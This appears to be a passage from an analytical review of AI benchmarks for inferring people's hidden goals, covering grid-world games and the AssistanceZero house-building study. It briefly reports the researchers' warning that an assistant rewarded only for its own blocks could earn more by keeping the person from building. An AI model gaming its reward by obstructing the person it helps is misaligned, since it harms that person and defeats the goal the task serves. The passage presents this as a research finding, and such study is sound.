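On the largest grid, 10 by 10, each of five models played 50 games:

| Model | Games won | Average score in won games | Average steps in won games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | −22.3 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | −8.8 | 52.7 |
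| GPT-5 mini | 30% | −2.2 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | −28.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | – | – |

GPT-5 mini also won in the fewest steps on both smaller grids, although it never had the highest success rate. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka take this as a sign that some models partly infer the unstated goals.

The evidence for this is weak. The model sees its running score every turn and reads in the instructions that actions have costs, so it needs only to guess that a higher score is better. The averages also leave out lost games, so a model that wins mainly when the keys are close will seem efficient whether or not it tries to save steps. No person appears in the game, so a model can at most guess what the designer had in mind.

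Another approach is to build grid worlds around human values, with several objectives that the agent has to balance. One developer of such benchmarks plans to start with the simplest worlds that contain the important objectives, then add details such as facial expressions or messages between agents where needed. But a value such as achievement is hard to express through the movements of a square, and people asked to judge whether the square has achieved something may often be wrong.

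### Helping someone build a house

Assistance games more closely resemble the test with a hidden score. A person and an assistant act in the same world and share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant has to infer it from the person's actions while helping. Its reward depends on the person's goal rather than their approval, so it gains nothing by just seeming helpful.

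Many of these games are still tiny. The running example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) has two possible goals, each a shape made of blocks. In a grid world from *MindZero* (2026), a person wants to join two blocks of particular colours, and the assistant's score is how much it speeds this up. The assistant has to decide when to commit to a guess about the goal, because a late guess saves little time and a wrong one can waste a lot. Acting together doesn't remove the older ambiguity about what the person wants. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that an early version of the framework considers only one environment, so several reward functions can still fit the person's behaviour.

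In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game in a Minecraft-like world of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. The person sees a plan of a house, but the assistant does not. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so specifying one can take around 1,300 bits, compared with 16 for the grid-world goal.

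An assistant trained with PPO, the algorithm that Cobbe and colleagues used on Procgen, hardly helped the person. Most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by keeping the person from building. Their method, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the house and the person's next action, then uses both predictions to plan.

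They compared it with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper. Both worked with a simulated person on houses that were not in the training set:

| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

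Real people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human assistant 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. In one case AssistanceZero made the walls too tall, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

The Boltzmann model described people poorly in this world. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a simulated builder that approximates it. After three minutes, the builder had finished 79% of a house on average, while real people had finished 25%. It was also far worse at predicting people's actions than a model trained on recordings of five players. The best simulated partners combined such recordings with planning. A noisier Boltzmann builder might have come closer to human speed, so the result is stronger evidence against this version than against Boltzmann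 models in general.

The experiment meets most of the conditions of the hidden-score test, because the experimenters know the person's goal, the assistant never sees it during play, and imitation fails. However, the assistant did see the right answers in training, where the program corrected its predictions against the actual plan of each house. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, using a large collection of written task descriptions instead of house plans. This would also teach the assistant only about wants that someone could write down.
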